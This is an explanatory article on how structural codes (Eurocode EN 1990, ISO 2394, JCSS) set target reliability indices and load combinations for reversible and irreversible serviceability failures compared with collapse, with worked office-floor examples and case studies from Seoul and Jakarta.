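# Why structural codes accept more frequent serviceability failures when the failure is reversible

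## What are reversible and irreversible serviceability failures?

Structural codes are the rules engineers follow when they design buildings, bridges and other load-bearing structures. Most of Europe shares one set, the Eurocodes, and other countries write their own. Every structure has some chance of failing, so the committees that write the codes decide how unlikely each kind of failure has to be. They accept a high chance that a floor will at some time shake or sag more than its users like, provided it recovers. They allow only a lower chance of damage that remains after the load has gone, and a minute chance of collapse. Denton (2010), in *EN1990*, a training lecture on the Eurocode that contains the common rules, lists the difference between temporary and lasting damage as one of that Eurocode's six key concepts.

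Shaking and sagging used to be minor worries. According to the International Organization for Standardization's *Deformations and displacements of buildings and building elements at serviceability limit states* (2022), designers before the 1960s used low permitted stresses, short spans and massive members, which made buildings so stiff that sagging rarely caused trouble. Stronger materials and more exact calculation have since produced longer, lighter floors, which move more.

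### One office floor, three failures

An exercise class might meet on a concrete office floor that spans eight metres between columns. If the rhythm of the jumping matches the rate at which the floor naturally bounces, each jump adds to the motion left over from the one before (engineers call this resonance), and the desks begin to shake. The shaking stops when the class stops, and nothing needs repair.

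Something similar happened in Seoul on 5 July 2011, when the Techno Mart tower shook for 10 to 15 minutes and its occupants evacuated (Chung, Park and Woo, 2016, *Vertical Shaking Accident and Cause Investigation of 39-story Office Building*). An emergency inspection found the structure safe. Two weeks later, AFP's *Gym workout caused tremor at Seoul building* (2011) reported that South Korean experts blamed a group on the 12th floor practising Tae Bo, a fast aerobic routine based on boxing and martial arts.

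The same floor can also sag because concrete creeps, meaning it keeps bending for years under a steady load. A brick partition standing on the slab is much stiffer and cannot bend with it, so a long stretch of the wall loses its support and the wall cracks. Tonkin's *The Deflection of Reinforced Concrete*, from an Australian engineering consultancy, treats this as the usual long-term outcome.

*Deflection preliminary vibration effects on Structural Elements* (Camilleri, 2011) cites deflection limits from the British concrete code BS 8110. Brittle finishes are generally damaged once deflection exceeds 1/500 of the span or 20 mm, whichever is less, but people notice sag only at 1/250 of the span. For an eight-metre floor, these limits are 16 mm and 32 mm, so a wall can crack before anyone sees that the floor has sagged. Tonkin holds that even a limit of 1/1000 of the span, 8 mm here, will not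 reliably prevent cracking in a masonry wall without movement joints.

A floor can also collapse. On 15 January 2018, a mezzanine floor in the Jakarta stock exchange tower fell into the lobby and injured at least 75 people, most of them visiting students. Nearly 100 students had gathered in one spot. DW's *Indonesia Stock Exchange reopens after collapse* (2018) recorded no deaths. According to ICC's *Report on Indonesia Stock Exchange walkway collapse released*, the public works ministry's preliminary finding was that several cables broke away from the ceiling, possibly because of loose or corroded joints.

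### Limit states

Engineers handle all three events with one idea, the limit state, which is the boundary between a condition of the structure that people want and one that they do not. Passing that boundary is called an exceedance. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, counts any structure on the wrong side of the boundary as having failed. In this literature, a floor that vibrates too much for ten minutes has therefore "failed", just as a collapsed one has.

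An ultimate limit state concerns collapse or the loss of load-carrying capacity, including overturning, rupture, buckling and fatigue failure. A serviceability limit state concerns normal use, including comfort, appearance, durability and whether doors still close. The 2023 edition of the *Eurocode*, which members of CEN, the European standards body, must adopt by September 2027, keeps this division. It also classes partitions as "elements other than structural", with the lowest consequence of failure. So a slab that cracks a partition has failed in serviceability, although the slab itself may be sound.

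In calculations, engineers write the boundary as a function g that is positive when the limit is met, zero at the limit state and negative when the limit is exceeded. For the partition on the eight-metre floor, g could be 16 mm minus the sag that occurs after the builders put up the partition.

### What "reversible" refers to

In *Principles of limit state design*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) defines an exceedance as irreversible if the damage or malfunction "will remain until the structure has been repaired", and as reversible if it lasts only as long as its cause. ISO lists the JCSS model code as one of the foundations of its own reliability standard. The Seoul shaking was reversible because it ended without any work on the structure, whereas the cracked partition is irreversible. JCSS adds that exceeding an ultimate limit state is almost always irreversible and that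 the first exceedance counts as failure.

An irreversible failure can therefore still be repairable. The exceedance that cracked the partition counts as irreversible even if a decorator can fill the crack in a day, because the crack would have stayed without the repair. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), reconfirmed in May 2026, describes an irreversible limit state as one that "will remain permanently exceeded" after the load has gone. The same document defines repair as restoring the condition of a damaged structure, so it makes sense to read "permanently" as the JCSS does, to mean lasting unless someone intervenes.

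"Reversible" and "irreversible" describe the exceedance of a serviceability limit and its effects, and one load can produce both kinds. A crowded office party bends the floor slab by a few millimetres, and the slab springs back when the guests leave. If the bending also cracked a wall, the crack remains. However, JCSS lists temporarily wide cracks, which close again, among the reversible cases. Sag under the slab's own weight is harder to classify. Part of it would disappear if the weight were removed, but the weight is permanent, so for the building's occupants that part is as lasting as the sag caused by creep.

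### Four properties that people confuse

In ordinary speech, calling an effect "reversible" tends to suggest, reassuringly, that it ends by itself, can be repaired, is small, and threatens nobody's life. The engineering term means only that the effect ends by itself. An effect in a real building can easily end by itself without having the other three qualities, or have them without ending by itself.

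An irreversible failure can be minor and repairable, as it was in a five-storey Sydney office building from 1986 that Tonkin surveyed. Its floor slabs were 220 mm thick, while the code's recommended proportions implied about 305 mm. At two places on a 9.5 m span, the slab had sunk 55 and 65 mm. The builders had been told to set the slab 15 mm high in the middle to allow for this, but that still left a visible sag of 40 to 50 mm, more than the 38 mm at which sag becomes noticeable according to BS 8110. Calculations showed that the slab was strong enough for office use. The owner could have levelled the floors with a new topping but decided against it because the occupants did not mind the slope enough to justify the cost.

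The Seoul case is nearly the opposite. The exceedance ended by itself and left the structure unharmed, but it was not small. AFP reported that hundreds fled in panic. Evacuating the upper floors took a long time, and Chung and colleagues describe public anxiety that grew as the press speculated about sinking foundations and wind. A reversible failure can do considerable harm while it lasts, and some losses, such as a working day or a tenant's confidence, are not recovered when the shaking stops.

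Danger to life is the hardest of the four to separate cleanly. JCSS's *Target Reliability* states that serviceability failures are "by definition" not associated with loss of life or limb. That settles how engineers should classify failures, but a floor that moves too much may still endanger people. The statements of intent that Canada's National Research Council (NRC) publishes for the country's building code list excessive floor deflection or vibration as something that could make people lose their balance, trip or fall.

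A serviceability failure can also develop into an ultimate failure. *Serviceability criteria for buildings*, from New Zealand's building research association, BRANZ, describes deflection problems that range from annoying vibration to, infrequently, structural failure. Cracks in concrete are a familiar example, because they let in salt that corrodes the steel inside. Where a serviceability failure could lead to an ultimate one, ISO advises designers to consider a higher reliability than serviceability alone would require. Designers therefore have to check in each case the assumption that a serviceability failure would endanger nobody.

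A failure is correctable if people can detect it and repair it in time and at a bearable cost, so correctability depends on more than whether repair is physically possible. The Sydney floors were correctable, but the owner chose not to correct them. The Jakarta floor was not correctable on the day it collapsed, because although many of the students felt a tremor just beforehand, the floor sheared away within seconds, leaving no time for repair. Standards have long taken this kind of warning into account. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (1998) already called for higher reliability where a collapse would come suddenly than where people would have time to limit the consequences.

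Even a collapsed building can be replaced, and the reliability levels that JCSS recommends assume that owners will systematically rebuild or repair whatever fails. Any deaths caused by the collapse are still irreversible.

### The reliability index

Failure probabilities in this field run from about one half to less than one in a million, and long strings of zeros are easy to misread. Engineers therefore restate them as a reliability index, written β (beta). The definition in JCSS's *Reliability* is

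β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

where P is the probability of failure. Φ belongs to the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Give Φ a point on the horizontal axis and it returns the share of the curve lying to the left of that point. Φ⁻¹ works backwards, from a share to a point. Small shares lie far out on the left, where the points are negative, and the minus sign turns them into positive numbers. A higher β thus means a rarer failure.

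The partition gives a worked case. Suppose the designer expects the slab to sag 10 mm after the wall goes up, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and takes 16 mm as the limit. On average g is 6 mm, which is one and a half standard deviations away from zero. If the sag follows a bell curve, β is 1.5 and the chance of an exceedance is about 0.067. In simple cases like this one, β is just the distance between the expected condition and the limit state, counted in standard deviations. (The 16 mm is itself a simplification. Some walls crack sooner than others, and JCSS recommends in principle treating the limit as uncertain too.)

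| β | Probability of failure | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 2.9 | 0.0019 | 540 |
| 3.8 | 0.00007 | 14,000 |
| 4.7 | 0.0000013 | 770,000 |

The same increase in β reduces the probability of failure by a larger factor when β is already high. Going from 0 to 1.5 makes failure about seven times rarer, while the smaller step from 3.8 to 4.7 makes it more than fifty times rarer. Vrouwenvelder gives a quick approximation, P = 10^−β, for β between 1 and 4. It is rough, giving about half the true probability at 1.5 and about twice the true probability at 3.8.

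A failure probability means little without its reference period, the length of time it covers, which is usually one year or the design life. The same floor has a lower β over fifty years than over one, because it has more chances to fail.

The formula P₅₀ = 1 − (1 − P₁)⁵⁰ converts the probability of failure in one year, P₁, into the probability over fifty years, P₅₀, assuming that each year is an independent trial. Under that assumption, a β of 4.7 for one year becomes roughly 3.8 for fifty, and the two numbers express nearly the same requirement. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, point out that the years are not independent, because a structure that was weak when built stays weak. In their calculation for a concrete bridge, with no decay and no growth in traffic, the yearly risk was highest at the start and fell afterwards,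 because a bridge that has survived for some years is less likely to be one of the weak ones. The formula spreads the risk evenly over the fifty years, so it understates the risk in the early years.

The probability of failure within a set period describes reversible exceedances less well than irreversible ones. A wall cracks once, so the probability that it cracks within fifty years is clear enough. A floor can shake too much, recover, and later shake too much again. For reversible limit states, ISO therefore treats the frequency of exceedance as an important consideration, and designers need rules for how often, or for how long, a structure may exceed a limit.

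## What reliability do the codes ask for in each case?

Codes express how rare a failure should be as a target reliability index, β. The fullest set of targets appears in ISO 2394:1998, the older edition of *General principles on reliability for structures*. *Target Reliability Levels in Eurocodes and ISO Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2015) reports that this edition recommended a β of 0 for reversible serviceability limit states, 1.5 for irreversible ones, and 3.1, 3.8 or 4.3 for ultimate limit states. Each target applies to the whole lifetime of the structure.

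The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the Eurocode with the common rules, sets the same target of 1.5 over fifty years for irreversible serviceability, and 3.8 for the collapse of ordinary homes and offices. For a single year, these targets are 2.9 and 4.7. The fifty-year collapse target is lower for farm buildings (3.3) and higher for grandstands and public buildings (4.3). Fatigue has a separate range. EN 1990's table has no row for reversible limit states, although Holický and colleagues draw a line at 0 for both EN 1990 and ISO in their comparison.

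The JCSS model code sets target reliability indices only for a one-year reference period. For irreversible serviceability failures, it proposes an index of 1.3 where extra safety is expensive, 1.7 where the cost is normal and 2.3 where it is cheap. It gives no general value for reversible failures.

| Document | Period | Reversible | Irreversible | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 2394:1998 | lifetime | 0 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
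| EN 1990:2002 | 50 years | – | 1.5 | 3.3 to 4.3, usually 3.8 |
| EN 1990:2002 | 1 year | – | 2.9 | 4.2 to 5.2, usually 4.7 |
| JCSS | 1 year | – | 1.3 to 2.3 | 3.1 to 4.7, usually 4.2 |

### The targets as odds

Suppose 100,000 floors each just meet their lifetime targets. About 50,000 would exceed a reversible limit at some time, about 6,700 would exceed an irreversible one, and about 7 would collapse, taking a reliability index of 3.8 as the collapse target. Committees accept lasting serviceability damage roughly 900 times as often as collapse, and reversible exceedance about seven times as often as lasting damage.

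The figure of 900 depends heavily on the collapse target. With the irreversible target held at 1.5, the ratio is about 70 for a collapse target of 3.1 and nearly 8,000 for one of 4.3. Even a ratio of 70 is much larger than the sevenfold difference between reversible and irreversible exceedance. Reversibility therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the difference in accepted failure probability between a shaking floor and a collapsed one.

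For the partition on the eight-metre floor, where the limit is 16 mm, an expected sag of 10 mm gave a β of 1.5. A β of 0 would allow an expected sag of 16 mm, leaving no margin. If a committee wanted cracked partitions to be as rare as collapses, with a β of 3.8, the expected sag could be only 0.8 mm (assuming the same standard deviation), and the slab would have to be far stiffer.

These probabilities are calculated for structures as designed. JCSS excludes failures due to human error or ignorance from its collapse targets, so 7 in 100,000 is not a forecast of how many floors will collapse.

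The meaning of the 50,000 figure depends on what counts as failure for a reversible limit state. Under ISO 2394:1998, the first exceedance was a failure only if no exceedance was acceptable. Otherwise, the structure failed when it exceeded the limit for longer or more often than specified. If an owner accepts ten episodes of shaking a year, the floor does not fail until the eleventh in a year. So a failure probability of one half could describe a floor that has an even chance of shaking once in its life, or one that shakes every month and has an even chance of exceeding its allowance.

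### Reversibility as a mild consequence

The values 0 and 1.5 come from a table in ISO 2394:1998 that sets the target reliability by the consequences of failure and the relative cost of making the structure safer. The table has no row or column for reversibility.

| Consequences of failure | Safety is expensive | Moderate cost | Safety is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Some | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
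| Moderate | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Great | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The target for reversible limit states is in the table cell for small consequences and expensive safety measures. The target for irreversible ones is in the next cell down, where the consequences are "some". The three collapse targets fill the row for great consequences. A reversible exceedance therefore gets a low target because its consequences are usually mild, and the table includes no further reduction for exceedances that end by themselves.

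By this logic, a reversible exceedance with serious consequences should get a higher target. The consequences of the Seoul shaking, for example, seem more than small. Moving that case two rows down, to "moderate", would raise the target from 0 to 2.3 and make such an event nearly fifty times rarer.

The target also depends heavily on the cost of safety measures. In the row for small consequences, going from high cost to moderate cost raises β from 0 to 1.3, which makes failure about five times rarer. A nuisance that is cheap to prevent would get 2.3, well above the 1.5 for lasting damage that is expensive to prevent. Holický and colleagues, however, read ISO's serviceability targets of 0 and 1.5 as applying whatever the safety measures cost.

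JCSS does vary its targets with cost. For irreversible cases they range from 1.3 to 2.3, which lowers the accepted probability of failure in one year from about 10% to about 1%. Proportionally, that is a slightly larger change than ISO made between reversible and irreversible cases. JCSS also accepts variations of about 0.3 around each target. A target of 1.7 therefore covers values from 1.4 to 2.0, or yearly probabilities from about 8% to 2%, so the first decimal place has little significance.

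### From one year to fifty

JCSS's targets are for one year and the figure of 1.5 is for a lifetime, so one must be converted before they can be compared, even though the numbers look close. If the years are independent, P₅₀ = 1 − (1 − P₁)⁵⁰ converts a yearly failure probability into a 50-year one.

EN 1990 sets a yearly target β of 2.9 for irreversible serviceability, which corresponds to a probability P₁ of 0.00187 that the limit is exceeded in a given year. The probability of fifty years without an exceedance is then 0.99813⁵⁰, or about 0.911, and the probability of at least one exceedance is about 0.089. That corresponds to a β of about 1.35, which is reasonably close to EN 1990's fifty-year target of 1.5.

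For the JCSS target of 1.7, the same steps give a P₁ of 0.045. The chance of fifty years without an exceedance is then only about 0.10, so the probability of at least one is 0.90. The corresponding β is about −1.3, which is negative because failure is more likely than not.

Taken at face value, this would mean that JCSS accepts cracking in nine out of ten partitions during the life of a building, while ISO 2394:1998 allowed no more than half of all floors to exceed a limit when doing so causes no lasting damage. Lasting damage would then have the looser target, which is the reverse of what both documents intend. The yearly targets in JCSS and EN 1990 also differ widely, since the JCSS β of 1.7 allows irreversible exceedance about 24 times as often as the EN 1990 β of 2.9.

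### Why independent years are a doubtful assumption

Holický and colleagues question the conversion's assumption of full independence, "particularly in the case of serviceability limit states". They argue that assuming partial or full dependence would give higher, more reasonable lifetime values.

The objection already raised for bridges applies strongly to sag. Each year's worst storm or heaviest traffic is independent of the previous year's, but sag depends mostly on lasting properties such as the slab's thickness and its own weight. De Vries and colleagues also treat the error in the engineer's calculation model as constant, so a model that underestimates a floor's sag does so throughout the floor's life.

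Holický and colleagues allow for this by replacing the exponent 50 with 50/k, where k is the number of years for which conditions stay the same. They suggest a k of 1 where weather or traffic governs, and 5 to 10 for office buildings, where the main load is furniture and equipment that changes only when the tenants change. Where lasting properties dominate, as in masonry and foundations, k is the whole period. Their formula gives these results for the JCSS target of 1.7.

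| Years between fresh draws (k) | Draws in 50 years | Chance of exceedance in 50 years | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% | −1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 37% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.7 |

The assumption about dependence between years changes the fifty-year failure probability by a factor of twenty. If the years are fully dependent, JCSS's one-year reliability index of 1.7 is also 1.7 over fifty years. That is close to the 1.5 in the other two documents, and it resolves the puzzle of the nine cracked partitions.

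EN 1990 then has the opposite problem, because its targets of 2.9 for one year and 1.5 for fifty years are consistent only if the years are independent. If the years are fully dependent, a floor that just meets 2.9 for one year also has 2.9 over fifty, and its chance of cracking the wall is about 1/36 of what the fifty-year target allows. No single assumption about dependence makes all the published numbers agree. For most floors, the dependence between years is probably somewhere between these extremes, and it will differ between a roof under snow and a slab under its own weight.

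The same issue affects collapse, but to a lesser extent. Holický and colleagues repeat Vrouwenvelder's earlier suggestion that a lifetime reliability index of 3.8 corresponds better to a one-year index of 4.5 than to 4.7. Using 4.5 would raise the accepted yearly probability of collapse from about 1.3 to 3.4 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also found that the Eurocode's annual requirement for collapse is conservative.

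For practical design, Holický and colleagues recommend avoiding the conversion by setting the reference period equal to the design life, commonly fifty years for buildings and a hundred for bridges. They recommend target reliability indices of 0 for reversible serviceability, 1.5 for irreversible serviceability and 3.8 for the collapse of ordinary structures. These lifetime figures are also more dependable for comparing the three kinds of failure, because ISO and EN 1990 agree on them and using them doesn't require guessing how closely one year resembles the next.

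### The current documents

ISO has replaced the 1998 standard with ISO 2394:2015, which describes the older requirements in its introduction as "of a heuristic character" and bases the new ones on risk and socio-economics. It keeps the definitions of reversible and irreversible limit states. According to Holický and colleagues, who worked from the final draft, the new edition adopts JCSS's yearly targets for collapse and adds minimum yearly values of 3.1, 3.7 and 4.2, depending on how much it costs to save a life by making structures safer.

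Those numbers all concern ultimate limit states. Holický and colleagues included the 2015 draft when they compared collapse targets, but for serviceability they used only the 1998 edition, EN 1990 and the JCSS code. This suggests that the 2015 edition has no serviceability figures, and that ISO removed the target of 0 for reversible cases from its general standard along with the old table.

ISO/TR 4553:2022, the technical report on deformations, repeats JCSS's yearly values for irreversible limit states and has no row for reversible ones. However, in a paragraph that opens with reversible limit states, it cites ISO 13822:2010, a standard for assessing existing structures, which suggests a β of 0 over the remaining working life. The report describes targets of this kind as "usually more conservative" than the JCSS values.

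A target β of 0 over the remaining life can be stricter than a yearly target of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.3 because it covers a longer period. If years are independent, a floor with a yearly β of 1.7 has a better than even chance of exceeding its limit after about fifteen years, so allowing only an even chance over a longer remaining life is stricter. If the years are strongly dependent, the target of 0 is looser. The report does not state which it assumes. It does note that owners and designers settle many serviceability requirements by agreement, so they can depart from any of these figures.

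The second-generation Eurocode leaves more to each country. National authorities decide the target reliability, with 3.8 as the "central" reference value, according to Formichi (2025) in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, also take 3.8 over fifty years as the target for collapse. They calculated that designs following the new rules would average between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three formulas for combining loads a country adopts. They warn against taking the absolute values too literally, because they depend on the model's assumptions.

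The reliability clause that Formichi quotes gives no number for serviceability. A note says only that different levels are "commonly adopted" for structural failure, serviceability and durability. Under the clause, the choice of level should depend on the possible consequences, how the failure happens (including whether it gives warning), public aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk. Reversibility is not listed, so a committee that wants to give it weight would presumably do so under consequences, much as ISO did in 1998.

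Annex C, which the committee has expanded to help national bodies set their targets, gives more detailed guidance. ISO's 2022 report cites a clause from the annex's 2020 draft as an example of a probabilistic framework for serviceability. The 2002 figures still matter in practice. According to the catalogue entry for the British edition of CEN's new text, engineers in the United Kingdom should keep using the first-generation Eurocodes, which the national standards body will withdraw on 30 March 2028.

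## How does the design check apply the difference?

A target reliability has a definite meaning only once failure is defined. Under the JCSS rules, a structure fails an irreversible serviceability limit state the first time it exceeds the limit. For reversible limit states, designers can define failure as the first exceedance, too much time beyond the limit, or too many exceedances, as under ISO 2394:1998. They can also combine these criteria.

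An operating theatre might need the strictest criterion, while the owner of an ordinary office might accept some shaking if it totals no more than a few days a year. A combined rule could limit both the number of episodes and the length of each. JCSS gives no numbers and advises designers to set limit values from "utility considerations", presumably the consequences of an exceedance for the people who use the building.

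### The same floor under different criteria

Suppose a floor exceeds its limit once in ten years on average, and each exceedance lasts a day. The expected number of exceedances over fifty years is five. If they occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of none is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, so the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Yet the expected time beyond the limit is only five days out of about 18,260, or 0.03%.

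This floor is almost certain to fail if an exceedance cracks a wall. If an exceedance only shakes desks, and the owner accepts shaking for 1% of the time, about 183 days of shaking are allowed and the floor will probably shake for about five. Limits on the number of episodes give results in between.

| What the owner accepts in 50 years | Chance of failure | β |
|---|---|---|
| No exceedance | 99.3% | −2.5 |
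| Up to 5 episodes | 38% | 0.3 |
| Up to 10 episodes | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| Up to 1% of the time | practically zero | very high |

The structure is the same in every row, but the definition of failure can change the permitted rate of exceedance more than the target β does. If the first exceedance counts as failure, the floor can exceed its limit only once in about 72 years for a β of 0 and once in about 720 years for a β of 1.5, a tenfold difference. If ten episodes are allowed, a β of 0 permits an exceedance about every five years, which is fifteen times the rate permitted when the first one counts.

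A floor can also have few enough exceedances but spend too long beyond the limit. If each exceedance lasted two months instead of a day, the floor would be just as likely to stay within ten exceedances, but on average it would spend about 1.6% of its life beyond the limit, more than the 1% allowed.

Ellingwood (1989), in *Serviceability Guidelines for Steel Structures*, reports that people tolerate accelerations ten or more times larger if the vibration dies away within ten cycles than if it continues.

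### Loads in place of probabilities

Designers seldom calculate probabilities like these. EN 1990 reduces a serviceability check to one comparison, E ≤ C, where E is the effect of the loads, such as the calculated sag, and C is the limit, such as 16 mm. Designers calculate E with a heavier load for irreversible limit states, such as lasting damage, than for reversible ones, such as temporary sag. Real loads exceed the lighter load more often, so a floor that only just passes under it will exceed its limit more often too.

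Permanent loads, such as the weight of the slab and of fixed equipment, have the symbol G in EN 1990. For each variable load, such as people, furniture, snow or wind, the check starts from a high value called the characteristic value, written here as Q. For snow and wind, Q has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, which means it is exceeded once in fifty years on average.

Three factors written with the Greek letter ψ (psi), none larger than 1, scale Q down:

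- ψ₀Q, the combination value, is for a second variable load that acts alongside the main one. Heavy snow and a packed office rarely coincide, so adding both at full strength would be too cautious.
- ψ₁Q, the frequent value, is a level that the load on a building exceeds for about 1% of the time.
- ψ₂Q, the quasi-permanent value, is a level that the load on a building's floor exceeds for about half of the time.

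The Eurocode then combines the loads in three ways. Q₁ is the main variable load, Qᵢ stands for each of the others, and Σ means adding them up. (The full formulas also include prestress, the force that tensioned steel puts into some concrete members.)

| Combination | Normal use | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | irreversible limit states | G + Q₁ + Σψ₀Qᵢ |
| Frequent | reversible limit states | G + ψ₁Q₁ + Σψ₂Qᵢ |
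| Quasi-permanent | long-term effects and appearance | G + ψ₂Q₁ + Σψ₂Qᵢ |

The frequent combination is in effect a time criterion. If a floor exactly meets its limit under the frequent load, it will exceed that limit for about 1% of its life, which is three or four days a year, or half a year in fifty. For road bridges, however, EN 1990 bases the frequent value on how often a load recurs, using the traffic load that returns once a week on average. The two definitions correspond to two of the JCSS criteria, time beyond the limit and number of exceedances.

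The characteristic combination comes closer to a rule that the first exceedance is a failure, but only loosely follows it. A snow load with a 2% chance of occurring each year has a 64% chance of occurring at least once in fifty years, so the load value alone cannot keep the probability of failure to the 6.7% that a β of 1.5 allows.

CEN requires designers to distinguish reversible from irreversible limit states. But it matches each type with a load combination only in notes, as the one "normally used". As Denton points out, the Eurocodes for particular materials generally specify the combination for each check. The temporary sag allowed in a building depends on both ψ and the limit that its owner and designer have agreed.

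### Where the ψ factors come from

In principle, a ψ factor comes from a record of a real load. ISO's 1988 addendum to its reliability standard describes the procedure. Observers record the load continuously and draw a horizontal line across the record at the level that the load exceeds for a chosen share of the time, such as 1%. They divide that level by the characteristic value to get ψ.

Such records are scarce. According to the addendum, continuous observation is often impossible or too expensive, and judgement must then fill the gaps in the data. CEN's recommended values are round numbers, and each country may change them. The 1% and 50% are therefore better read as the committees' targets than as measurements of any particular floor.

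The Eurocode's ψ₂ value of 0.3 for offices looks reasonable against one set of figures. Ellingwood puts the average load on an office floor at any moment at about 12 pounds per square foot, or roughly 0.6 kN/m². American engineers were then designing for between 25 and 50 pounds per square foot, so the average was between a quarter and a half of the design load.

### An office floor worked through

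For example, an office floor might carry a permanent load of 4 kN/m² and a characteristic imposed load, from people and furniture, of 3 kN/m². (1 kN/m² is about 100 kg on each square metre.) For offices, EN 1990 recommends ψ₀ = 0.7, ψ₁ = 0.5 and ψ₂ = 0.3.

| Check | Calculation | Design load (kN/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 3 | 9.9 |
| Irreversible serviceability | 4 + 3 | 7.0 |
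| Reversible serviceability | 4 + 0.5 × 3 | 5.5 |
| Long-term effects | 4 + 0.3 × 3 | 4.9 |

The floor has only one variable load, so the ψ₀ of 0.7 does not appear. It would apply, for example, if snow were the main variable load on a frame that also carried the office load.

The collapse check multiplies the characteristic loads by partial factors of 1.35 and 1.5 to add a safety margin. For serviceability, CEN normally sets these factors to 1. Countries may adopt an alternative pair of formulas for the collapse check, which would reduce the 9.9 to about 9.1.

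The collapse check also includes a margin on the material, so comparing 9.9 with 7.0 understates how much safer the floor is against collapse. The check generally uses a strength that only 5% of the material would fall below, and usually divides it by a further factor. The serviceability checks use the average stiffness with no reduction, so nearly all the caution in a sag check comes from the choice of load and limit.

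Checking for reversible rather than irreversible failure halves the imposed load but cuts the total load by only 21%, from 7.0 to 5.5 kN/m², because the permanent load stays the same. If sag is proportional to load, a slab that sags 16 mm under the heavier load sags about 12.6 mm under the lighter one. A slab that had to meet a 16 mm limit only under the lighter load could therefore be 21% less stiff. Stiffness grows roughly with the cube of thickness, so that slab would be about 8% thinner, ignoring the small saving in its own weight.

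The saving is only eight percent, even though the accepted frequencies differ greatly, so preventing lasting damage takes little extra concrete here. The gap between the two loads is quite different on other structures.

| Structure | Permanent | Variable | ψ₁ | Irreversible | Reversible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage floor | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4% |
| Assembly hall floor | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 13% |
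| Office floor | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 21% |
| Light office floor | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Light roof under lowland snow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 53% |

(The loads, in kN/m², are only for illustration; real storage floors usually carry more than 3. The ψ₁ values are those of EN 1990, and the snow value is the one for most of Europe below 1,000 metres.)

Goods in a store stay put, so their load is near its maximum much of the time and any sag it caused would last. Deep snow is rare in the lowlands, and a roof can sag under it for a few days without much harm. The two checks differ even more when there is a second variable load. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide, gives the combinations for snow with wind as G + S + 0.6W for irreversible limit states and G + 0.2S for reversible ones. Wind drops out of the reversible check because its ψ₂ is zero, since it is absent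 or weak more than half the time.

### Sag that lasts, and floors that shake

The Eurocode uses the lightest of the three combinations for long-term effects, including creep, even though creep sag lasts. It otherwise uses heavier loads for lasting effects because a brief peak can cause them. For example, a wall cracks when the slab beneath it bends too far, even if only for one evening. Creep depends on the steady load, and one crowded evening adds almost nothing to it. A creep calculation with the full 3 kN/m² of people and furniture would treat that load as permanent.

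The check for the partition on the eight-metre floor uses both kinds of load. For damage to finishes and partitions, EN 1990 counts only the sag that occurs after they are installed. Suppose the slab sags 1 mm immediately for every kN/m², and creep eventually adds one and a half times the immediate sag from any load that stays in place. The immediate sag under the permanent load, 4 mm, does not count because it happens before the partition is built. Creep under the quasi-permanent load of 4.9 kN/m² then adds about 7.4 mm, and the full imposed load adds 3 mm when the office is at its most crowded. The total is 10.4 mm, within the 16 mm limit.

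Using the frequent load instead would have reduced the last item to 1.5 mm and the total by about 14%, to 8.9 mm. Creep causes most of the sag that could damage the partition, and it is the same in either calculation. For a heavy concrete floor, estimating creep well may do more to protect the partition than choosing between the two combinations.

None of these combinations deals properly with the exercise class. They treat loads as stationary weights, but how much a floor shakes depends on the rhythm of the movement, the floor's mass and its damping (how quickly vibration dies away). EN 1990 therefore has a separate rule that the floor's natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates freely after being disturbed, should stay above an appropriate value.

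Ellingwood's calculations show that a steel beam can pass its sag check and still resonate. The customary American limit on sag is 1/360 of the span under the full imposed load. A typical eight-metre beam that just meets this limit has a natural frequency of about 4.3 cycles a second, within the range of 2 to 6 at which dancing, jumping and similar activities excite floors.

He also calculated how an eight-metre floor responds to people walking. At a natural frequency of 5 cycles a second, the peak acceleration was 2.6% of gravity, well above the 0.5 to 1% at which continuous vibration begins to annoy people. At 10 cycles a second it was about 0.6%, close to the level at which people begin to notice vibration. But natural frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so doubling the frequency takes four times the stiffness. Preventing this reversible failure could therefore require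 far more material than the 8% difference in slab thickness between the two sag checks.

### How the scheme developed

The combinations originally separated short-term effects from long-term ones, and the distinction between reversible and irreversible failures came later. *Actions on structures* (1981), a technical report written to help revise ISO's reliability standard, defines a load's frequent and quasi-permanent values by the share of time the load exceeds each. It suggests 5% for the frequent value and 50% or more for the quasi-permanent value. The Eurocode later used 1% for the frequent value in buildings.

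For serviceability, the report sets out a frequent combination for short-term effects and a quasi-permanent combination for long-term effects. It uses characteristic values "mainly" for collapse. The report mentions rare combinations for serviceability but leaves them for separate calibration, so it has no standard equivalent of the 7.0 kN/m² check in the office example. ISO credits earlier work, including principles developed by the JCSS and a European model code for concrete, so the ideas predate 1981.

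ISO's 1986 reliability standard lists excessive deformation, vibration and local damage as serviceability limit states, without sorting them by whether the effects last. The 1988 addendum comes much closer to the modern distinction. It separates "damage on building parts", such as cracking, from "bad function", such as unpleasant vibration. Damage depends on whether the load reaches a high value at all, so code writers should base the frequent value on how often the load crosses a given level. For bad function, they should base it on how long the load stays above that level.

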